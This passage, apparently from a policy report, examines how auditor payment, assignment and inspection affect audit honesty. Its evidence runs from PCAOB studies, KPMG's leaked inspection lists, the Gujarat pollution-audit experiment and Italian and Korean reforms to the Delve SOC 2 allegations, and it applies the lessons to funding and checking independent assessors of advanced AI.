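DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in American auditors' audits of internal controls, the auditors later issued more adverse opinions. These included more adverse opinions for clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, and who therefore deserved them, so auditors were not merely giving sound clients adverse opinions to please inspectors.

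Audit fees also rose, probably because auditors passed on the cost of fixing their methods. Inspection seems to have improved these audits partly by making them more expensive, even though no law set a minimum fee.

There were good reasons to expect a weaker result. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so a deficiency may be specific to one client. DeFond and Lennox also note that every deficiency they studied concerned insufficient work, and none showed that an auditor had missed or concealed an existing weakness. This makes the result especially relevant to hollowing out, since inspectors can see insufficient work in an audit file.

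Investors seem to have trusted reported profits more once audit inspections began. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* compares companies that inspections began to affect at different times, depending on their auditors and financial years. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after a company's auditor became subject to inspection. Earnings surprises should move prices more when investors trust the reported figures, though other reforms in the same years may have contributed to the stronger reaction.

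Inspection also drove some firms out of the market, and their exit may have helped. More than 600 small American auditors stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the auditors who left had been worse than those who stayed, and that their former clients became more likely to receive going-concern warnings from new auditors. In English local audit, by contrast, the people who left were often the experienced ones. A fall in the number of auditors can therefore mean that standards are rising or that fees are too low, depending on who leaves.

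### Leaked inspection lists and the lack of alternatives

Inspection works badly if auditors know which files the inspectors will read. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of planned inspections with help from former and current PCAOB employees. They reviewed some of the listed audits again and revised the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on its internal training exams.

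If one audit in 20 faces inspection, an auditor who knows which one can do it properly and save money on the other 19. The firm's PCAOB inspection results would then improve while most of its audits stayed the same or got worse. The same danger exists with any AI assessor whose work a regulator samples, and with any AI developer that learns the test questions in advance.

KPMG kept its place in the market. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, and if a regulator forced one firm to close, only three would remain. The independence rules can narrow the choice further. If a multinational bank has to replace one Big Four auditor and has hired another to design its accounting systems, it can choose only between the other two unless it ends the second contract early. Firm rotation rules require European companies to change auditors,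 but large companies usually move to another Big Four firm.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The levy protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects, but not from the government. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced four of the PCAOB's five members and made Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, its chair, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

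The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026. Board members' pay fell by 42%, and the chair's by 52%. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* describes a staff cut from 864 to 817. The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

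Enforcement had already slowed in 2025, when the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions, 27% fewer than in 2024 (Cornerstone Research, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). The PCAOB has since reorganised its enforcement staff into five units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*), and in August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

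The new five-year strategy focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is a reasonable way to spend a smaller budget, but it may do little about inadequate testing. If most companies' accounts are sound, an auditor can skip tests for years before a client's failure exposes the omissions.

The latest inspection results are hard to interpret. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds of the 2025 fall happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the firms persuaded the PCAOB's members or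 the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but audits may really have improved, as EY says of its own, or inspectors may have picked easier ones. His best evidence is circumstantial. The PCAOB published a study of the smaller improvement a year earlier but nothing comparable about this one. To learn from these figures whether automation has made audits better, one would first have to know whether the inspectors had changed.

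In September 2026 the PCAOB also dropped a safeguard of its own. Its 2024 quality control standard, QC 1000, had required firms with more than 100 listed clients to have an outsider review how they judged their own controls. The audit firm would have chosen and paid the reviewer and could have removed them. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis argued the reviewer might therefore prefer to protect the relationship. The same objection applies to auditors and to most of the assessors that AI companies hire.

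Members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group replied that firms need some independent challenge, and that the PCAOB had overestimated the cost by comparing the reviewer with a director of a large company. George Botic, the only board member to remain after the SEC's changes, voted for the package but was disappointed that it did not keep the reviewer for the five largest firms. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the amendments in November and that the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

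Logothetis now wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and to use individual audits mainly to check whether those systems work. He says inspectors will still read files, and may read more of them in some cases. *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech from within the PCAOB, warns that reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve quality. The disagreement matters more as audits become automated. If a firm uses the same program in thousands of audits, inspectors may learn more by testing the program than by reading another fifty files. But they would still need the files to see whether anyone had followed up on what the program found.

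## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

The American and European reforms left companies paying their own auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010. For half of a group of factories, they changed who chose the auditor, who paid it, how much it earned and whether anyone checked its readings. The other factories kept hiring auditors as before. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and said they knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had changed auditors' incentives so fundamentally.

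### An audit that cost less than its measurements

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's air and water emissions, and send their readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten in the EU. Each audit team needed qualified staff and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

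These rules did not keep the price above the cost of the work. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), and people in the market said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. At those prices, auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

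The researchers sent engineers to measure the same emissions again. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

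Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor protecting a client has no reason to overstate its pollution, so these reports suggest that auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything. In DeAngelo's terms, they were failing both to find problems and to report them. The two failures went together because a plant that has agreed on the result in advance gains nothing by paying for samples.

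Everyone involved knew that the audits were unreliable. The board hardly used them. Industry went to court to have them abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

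1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and leave a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
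4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, and divided it by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and for air pollutants, and then averaged the two results:

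*score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2*

An auditor whose readings all matched scored zero. A negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution overall. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could also score close to zero, which is a weakness of the formula.

### Honest readings and cleaner plants

Auditors became much more truthful under the new system:

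| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the scheme.

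The new system led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% fall. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

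Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties explain this pattern, because honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. When a plant exceeded it more than tenfold, the board did so in over 70%.

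The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Under both systems, roughly 30% filed no report in a given year. Even so, the researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water.

### Who paid, how much, and who checked

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. The researchers introduced the first three together because they had too few plants to test each separately. The trial therefore doesn't clearly establish whether higher fees make auditors honest or whether it is enough for someone else to pay them.

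The higher fee made honest audits affordable, but it is unlikely to have been enough to make auditors do them. Although it paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old average, Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who did the work properly earned about 5,000 rupees less than one who had skipped it under the old system, while one who kept inventing readings would have gained the full 21,000.

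The checking was probably responsible for the more accurate reporting. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison is weaker than the main trial because the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors with a recently re-measured client reported more accurately at plants in the old system.

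The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the auditors' work, they can keep a higher fee for themselves or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks some of their readings. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they can't afford to take the samples. English councils had something close to this last arrangement, with auditors appointed centrally at a low price, although those auditors mostly responded by finishing late.

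The Gujarat system also suggests a way to lower fees when automation makes audits cheaper. If new sensors cut the cost of a proper audit from 40,000 rupees to 30,000, the administrator could lower the fee from 45,000 to 35,000, leave the auditor's margin unchanged, and use repeat measurements to check whether accuracy had suffered. When KPMG bargained with Grant Thornton, nobody outside the two firms had the information to do this.

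### Random assignment elsewhere

An Italian reform helps separate the effect of how auditors are assigned from that of their fees. Until 2011, mayors effectively chose the accountants who audited their municipalities' budgets. A new law replaced this with a random draw, starting in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended. National rules on pay, including a minimum meant to cover the cost of the job, stayed the same.

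Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had already received a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting. With randomly drawn auditors, debt repayments rose by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%. Municipalities collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by doing more to pursue people who had been avoiding it, and did not cut spending.

Even this reform changed more than how auditors were assigned. It nearly ended reappointments, which 57% of auditors had previously received, and almost 14,000 new people joined the pool. These newcomers accounted for most of the improvement in small municipalities, but larger municipalities, where auditors needed previous experience in the job, also improved. The study measures municipal finances rather than the accuracy of audits, so it supports random assignment less directly than the Gujarat trial does. It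 is still useful evidence about work that outsiders cannot easily repeat, because these auditors advised on budgets as well as checking them.

South Korea has used a part-time version since 2019. A company covered by the scheme chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that appointment by the regulator was associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by looking for signs that companies had artificially smoothed their profits. Companies complained about the cost. The average audit fee at listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later, according to a survey cited in The Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. The standard audit hours that Korea introduced in the same period probably account for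 part of the increase.

Gujarat extended its reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed price. The plants are funding the audits again, but they cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Control over those two decisions may matter more for independence than who pays.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment part of its national Environment Audit Rules. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so it is not yet clear whether auditors will earn enough to do the work. They also allow auditors to do audits commissioned by a project's own developer, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

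### Other ways to pay for AI assessment

Most assessors of the most advanced AI models are funded by donations, payments from AI companies, or both. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list as alternatives insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry levy, or some mixture. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence about how any of them works.

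Tech Policy Press published a fairly detailed plan for a levy in July 2025. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. It would owe the same amount whichever assessor it got and whatever the assessor found, so it would gain nothing by threatening to switch assessors.

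The plan's weak point is who controls the fund. An independent non-profit would run it, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An industry fund could come to favour low fees, as PSAA did in England. The levy would also depend on investment rather than on how much testing is needed. If companies stopped building data centres for a year, assessors would lose income even though existing models were still in use.

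A law could make contributions compulsory and let a public body choose the assessor. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that companies pay for verification without choosing the verifier, through a fund modelled on the fees drug companies pay for product reviews. ARI (2026), an American policy group, proposes that the government examine developers itself and, in the final phase, assign one accredited verifier for each type of risk. Both proposals make it harder for companies to choose a lenient assessor, but both rely on a public body to set an adequate fee and resist pressure to cut it.

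Insurers have a different reason to want accurate assessments. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have to pay claims if they underestimated the danger, and would lose customers to rivals if they overestimated it. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that burned down.

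This works best for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. If a developer has a 2% chance of causing a large claim each year, an insurer that never assesses the developer has an 82% chance of going ten years without paying such a claim. During that time it can undercut rivals that pay for assessments, so competition between insurers can put the same pressure on fees as competition between auditors.

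For catastrophes, insurers also have too little at stake. Suppose an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage has a 1% chance each year, and the insurer has only $1 billion to lose. An assessment that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would pay at most $5 million for it. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, and wants insurers to disclose their assessments and governments to keep monitoring those risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also considers moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. For insurance to reduce risk overall, the insurer has to improve safety by more than its cover weakens it.

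Business customers could refuse to buy AI systems that no independent auditor has examined. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that pressure from customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits even if no law requires them. Arranging payment is harder. An assessment that costs $1 million might be worth $100,000 to each of 50 customers, or $5 million in all, but no single customer would pay for it. Customers also seldom have the access to developers' information that a thorough assessment needs, and they have less reason to pay for tests of risks to other people.

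Donors have no reason to want a lenient report, and assessors funded by donations don't have to win contracts on price. But a developer can still refuse to let an assessor test its next model. As Brundage and colleagues point out, assessors that need continued access may avoid findings that would annoy the developer, whoever pays them. In Gujarat, the law required plants to have an audit, and they could not reject the auditor assigned to them. A fund that pays AI assessors would achieve much less if developers could still decide which assessors test their models.

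### Checking the checkers of AI

The engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement with the same equipment, at the same outlet, and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests come close to this. A second assessor can run the same questions on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined, so a repeat test on an updated model could give a different result from the first even if both assessors were careful.

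Chance can also make honest assessors disagree. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to 3% of requests designed to elicit them, two assessors who each try 200 such requests could easily report 2% and 4%. An administrator who tied their pay to matching each other on a single test would mostly be rewarding luck. Many repeated tests would fix this, and automation should make them cheap.

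More tests would not settle whether a company's safeguards are good enough, or whether its managers would delay a profitable release after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague, which leaves an assessor little specific to verify. A second assessor could reread the evidence and interview the same people, but a different conclusion would not prove that the first had been careless or dishonest. Bonuses for accuracy could even draw assessors away from these questions towards ones an administrator can score.

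A regulator could instead plant a problem and see whether the assessor finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends secretly changing a fact and checking whether the monitor reports the change. For AI, the regulator might give assessors a test copy of a model with a hidden flaw, or a set of safety records with a missing approval. This would measure how well assessors look for problems, but an assessor that recognised the test could behave better than usual, and one that reported a planted flaw might still hide a real one to avoid losing a client.

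Random assignment requires enough qualified people to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, and Italy had over 150,000 accountants who could act as auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes in January 2026. Many of these organisations concentrate on one kind of danger, such as deception by models or biological weapons. If only one of them can test for a particular danger, random assignment will select it every time.

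Guaranteed work might attract more assessors, as the Italian reform attracted new auditors, but an accountant can learn municipal budgets faster than most people can learn to test an advanced AI model. Each new assessor also has to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where such learning takes a long time. A longer term would let the assessor use that knowledge in more assessments, but it would also give the assessor and the developer more time to become friends.

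## Automated security compliance and the Delve allegations

Before the Gujarat reform, factories could buy an environmental audit for less than it cost to take the samples. American accountants now make a similar complaint about the price of SOC 2 reports, which software companies use to show business customers that they protect data. In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers accused the start-up Delve of writing the conclusions of such reports before any auditor had tested anything. Delve denies the accusation. Many of the firms that examine data security have also begun to examine AI, so AI assurance could develop the same problems.

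### What a SOC 2 report contains

The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, established System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. For a SOC 2 report, a company that handles other people's data describes its system and its controls, such as cutting off the accounts of employees who leave, and an outside accountant examines them. The examination can cover various combinations of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly, so two companies' SOC 2 reports may cover quite different things. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

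A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, although people often call it a certification. It provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial accounts. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that state law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to sign SOC 2 reports.

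The company, often with an adviser's help, describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to write the opinion at the front of the report and the tests and results for each control. The main allegation against Delve is that it wrote the auditor's parts too.

### What software can and cannot check

Clients used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Dozens of vendors now sell software that connects to a client's systems and collects much of this evidence automatically, according to the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

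Automation can make an examination better as well as cheaper. Suppose 200 people left a company during the year and five of them can still log in. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random has a 51% chance of missing all five. Software that compares the staff list with every account will find all five in seconds.

But if nobody connected the software to the customer database, and the five can still log in there, it will report no problems. In *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (2026), Adam Shnider of the security assessor Coalfire wants auditors to explain how they validated the automation. They should know whether it covered every relevant system, whether its rules match the requirements, how recent the data is and what happens when a check fails. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2026) adds that software cannot determine whether a company chose the right controls or has enough evidence. Both firms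 sell the human work they are defending, but the unconnected database suggests they have a point.

Software also cannot shorten the period that a Type II report covers. If an auditor has to establish that a control worked for three months, the company has to wait three months, however quickly the software collects the evidence.

Solid price figures are harder to find than complaints about low prices. Pawlicki mentions "exceedingly low flat-rate prices" without giving figures. The most detailed figures are in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by the anonymous customer who made the allegations. By this account, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, came down to $13,000, and then accepted $6,000 when the customer threatened to choose a competitor. These quotes come from one vendor, in 2025 or earlier, so they do not establish a market range. They also cover a package, so they do not show how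 much the auditor received.

The $6,000 package supposedly included ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. If the entire $6,000 had gone to the specialists, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the software or either audit. DeepDelver says that the penetration test never took place and that Delve said an automated scan would be enough.

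### The allegations

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and later raised $32 million. They promised to use AI to get companies through security audits in days. In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and other customers analysed the files and published their accusations the following March.

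The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for particular sentences and found that 493 contained the same clumsy description of cloud infrastructure. Commentators have since described those 493 reports as nearly identical. The searches alone show only that the reports shared some sentences, which might be harmless in a standard system description.

The auditor's sections are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. In every one, the auditor claimed it could not test certain controls because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key people's roles and no departing customers. If each company had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change of role, the chance that all 259 would is about 1 in 590,000. Even at 99%, it would be only 7%. The conclusions almost certainly came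 from a template.

Some of the drafts contained a favourable opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of its business or a signature. DeepDelver also accuses Delve of giving clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened and of marking employees as trained when they had done no training.

DeepDelver calls the accounting firms that signed the reports "certification mills". (Kelly's *Boardroom* (2026), in the trade magazine Internal Auditor, uses a similar term, "SOC audit mills", for cheap providers in general.) More than 99% of Delve's clients over six months allegedly went to one of two firms, which DeepDelver says worked from India through American shell companies. One of the two firms, Accorp, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

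The accuser, DeepDelver, is also open to criticism. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's software repeated the false claims in a customer's security questionnaire.

### Delve's answer and what others have established

Delve replied that it does not issue reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes Delve as a platform that organises evidence and prepares a draft, after which independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Delve says customers may choose their own auditor. It argues that reports overlap because companies adopt standard controls, and that its board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit.

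Standard controls explain why reports might list the same tests, but not why the results would be identical. Delve's better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, since an auditor could start from a template and replace its conclusions with real ones. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the template unchanged. To settle this, an investigator would need to compare the drafts with the signed reports and read the auditors' records of what they tested and when.

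In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some auditors from its network, halting any automation that touched audit work, and offering free re-audits and penetration tests. It had already promised to let customers see its communications with their auditors. None of this is an admission that reports were false, but it is hard to see why Delve would need to remove auditors who had all done their work properly.

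Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen the data to smear the company. That may be true, but it would not show that the stolen reports were fake.

Outsiders have established much less than DeepDelver alleges:

- Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills, in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Kocalar described it as "parting ways", as The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported. An investor can lose trust in a company without having determined what its auditors did.
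- The AICPA promised to act against any members found to have broken professional standards, worked without a licence or avoided its review programme, according to Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. This was a conditional promise, not a finding against anyone.
- Wispr Flow, a customer, audited itself and found gaps "between policy and implementation", according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. This supports the complaint about inaccurate policies, but doesn't show whether an auditor tested them.
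- A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. If so, the suit itself only adds allegations until a court rules on them.

The allegations were still unproven in late May, as Chio (2026) pointed out in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that helps businesses check their suppliers, so he had no commercial reason to play down the allegations.

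### How referrals can weaken an auditor

Accountants had described the same danger a month before the accusations against Delve appeared. Terry O'Brien, a director at the assessment firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that if you compare any five reports from some providers, "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". He competes with those providers, but his complaint is easy to check by comparing their reports.

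Many companies buy a SOC 2 report only because a contract requires one, so they want the document more than the information in it. Their customers could insist on better reports but often do not. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not answer them properly. A bad report therefore carries some commercial risk, though the company buying it may not discover this until after it has paid.

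The client usually meets the software vendor before the auditor. Vendors dominate online search results for SOC 2, and some refer their customers to accounting firms that have agreed to work with them. Those firms then have to please both the client and the vendor, which can send them many more clients.

Rules about dependence on a single client can miss an auditor's dependence on a vendor that refers clients to it. An auditor with 500 equally valuable clients would get 0.2% of its income from each, far below the EU's 15% threshold. But if one vendor had referred 450 of them and could send them elsewhere next year, that vendor would control 90% of the auditor's income.

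Having many clients is supposed to keep an auditor honest, because it could lose them all if it were caught hiding a problem. If this auditor would lose only the client concerned by reporting a problem, hiding it would pay only if the chance of being caught were below 0.2%. But if the vendor would respond to an unfavourable report by taking away all 450 clients, hiding the problem would pay at any chance below 90%. A vendor doesn't need to make this threat openly, because an auditor that has seen the vendor advertise a 100% pass rate can guess what the vendor expects.

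Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which sets out the AICPA's ethics guidance on these arrangements, lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor might sell a package that includes the examination and set the auditor's fee itself, or impose a fixed deadline. It might also make the auditor pay for access to the evidence, or forbid the auditor to disparage the vendor. Under the guidance, the auditor has to set its own fee. It may charge less because it knows the software well, but not because the vendor is selling the client something else. This distinction is sensible, but an outsider who sees only the package price can't tell which reason explains a low audit fee.

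Low prices also force auditors to take on many clients. Suppose a firm has five examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year. If it signs 100 reports, it can spend 90 hours on each. If it signs 1,000, it can spend nine, including time to read the client's description and write the report. Good software might save many of the 81 lost hours, but probably not all. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to ask how many clients an auditor has each year. They should also ask how many examiners the auditor has.

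Delve may be a poor example of what automation does to audits, because DeepDelver says the product contained hardly any automation. By that account, most of its integrations with other software were forms for uploading screenshots, and customers clicked "accept" on text that Delve had written in advance. Delve says it has more than 120 integrations and 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, the price was low because work was left undone, and the talk of AI made the price believable. A buyer who has read that AI makes audits cheaper has less reason to be suspicious of a $6,000 package.

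### Peer review and its blind spot

The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies, not SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports review one another instead, as auditors of public companies did before Sarbanes-Oxley. Each firm undergoes this peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

A new firm's first review is usually due 18 months after it joins the programme, so a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could issue 1,500 before anyone reviews it. During that time it can truthfully tell clients that it has enrolled, and Pearlman thinks many of them mistake enrolment for passing a review.

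Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up the records of 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations:

| Public record in March 2026 | Firms |
|---|---|
| Passed | 193 |
| Reviewed, but kept the result private | 31 |
| Review ageing or overdue | 17 |
| Never reviewed | 9 |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 |
| Failed | 4 |

Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a Delve competitor, and has an interest in making buyers choose their auditors more carefully. Still, three-quarters of the firms had a clean public result.

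A peer reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may not spot an audit mill, because its reports can look normal until they are compared with each other. The AICPA addressed this in a May 2026 alert to reviewers, which Tim Kindem, its technical director for peer review, describes in *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in Journal of Accountancy. When a firm's deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers should now compare several of its SOC 2 files, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor did not adapt them to each client, the work fails to meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its completed work.

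The AICPA also planned, starting in June 2026, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms and help them choose which files to examine. Experts already recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

Comparing five files should expose a crude template, but a firm could use a language model to write a different report for each client without doing any more testing. Reviewers would then need to check whether the evidence exists, perhaps by asking the client's staff if anyone tested the control. SOC 2 auditors face no check as demanding as Gujarat's unannounced repeat measurements.

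The AICPA's power over the worst offenders is limited too. It can discipline its members, but an unlicensed person who breaks state law by signing a report may not be one. Pawlicki stresses that most firms do the work properly. The AICPA is considering a quality centre whose members could display a badge, and it has proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

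Some of Delve's best-known customers left. Wispr Flow hired Drata, a rival platform, and Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, said it was hiring an independent firm. Lovable had moved to Vanta, another rival, before the accusations appeared. These moves show that reputation matters to some buyers, but they are not good evidence that buyers now pay more for a careful audit, because two of the three companies switched to a rival platform.

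### Testing AI agents every quarter

In October 2026 the AICPA extended SOC 2 towards AI assurance. It formed a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Schellman (2026) describes AIUC as a provider of certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. The partners offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The SOC 2 auditor examines the company's controls, and the AIUC-1 tests measure what the agent does.

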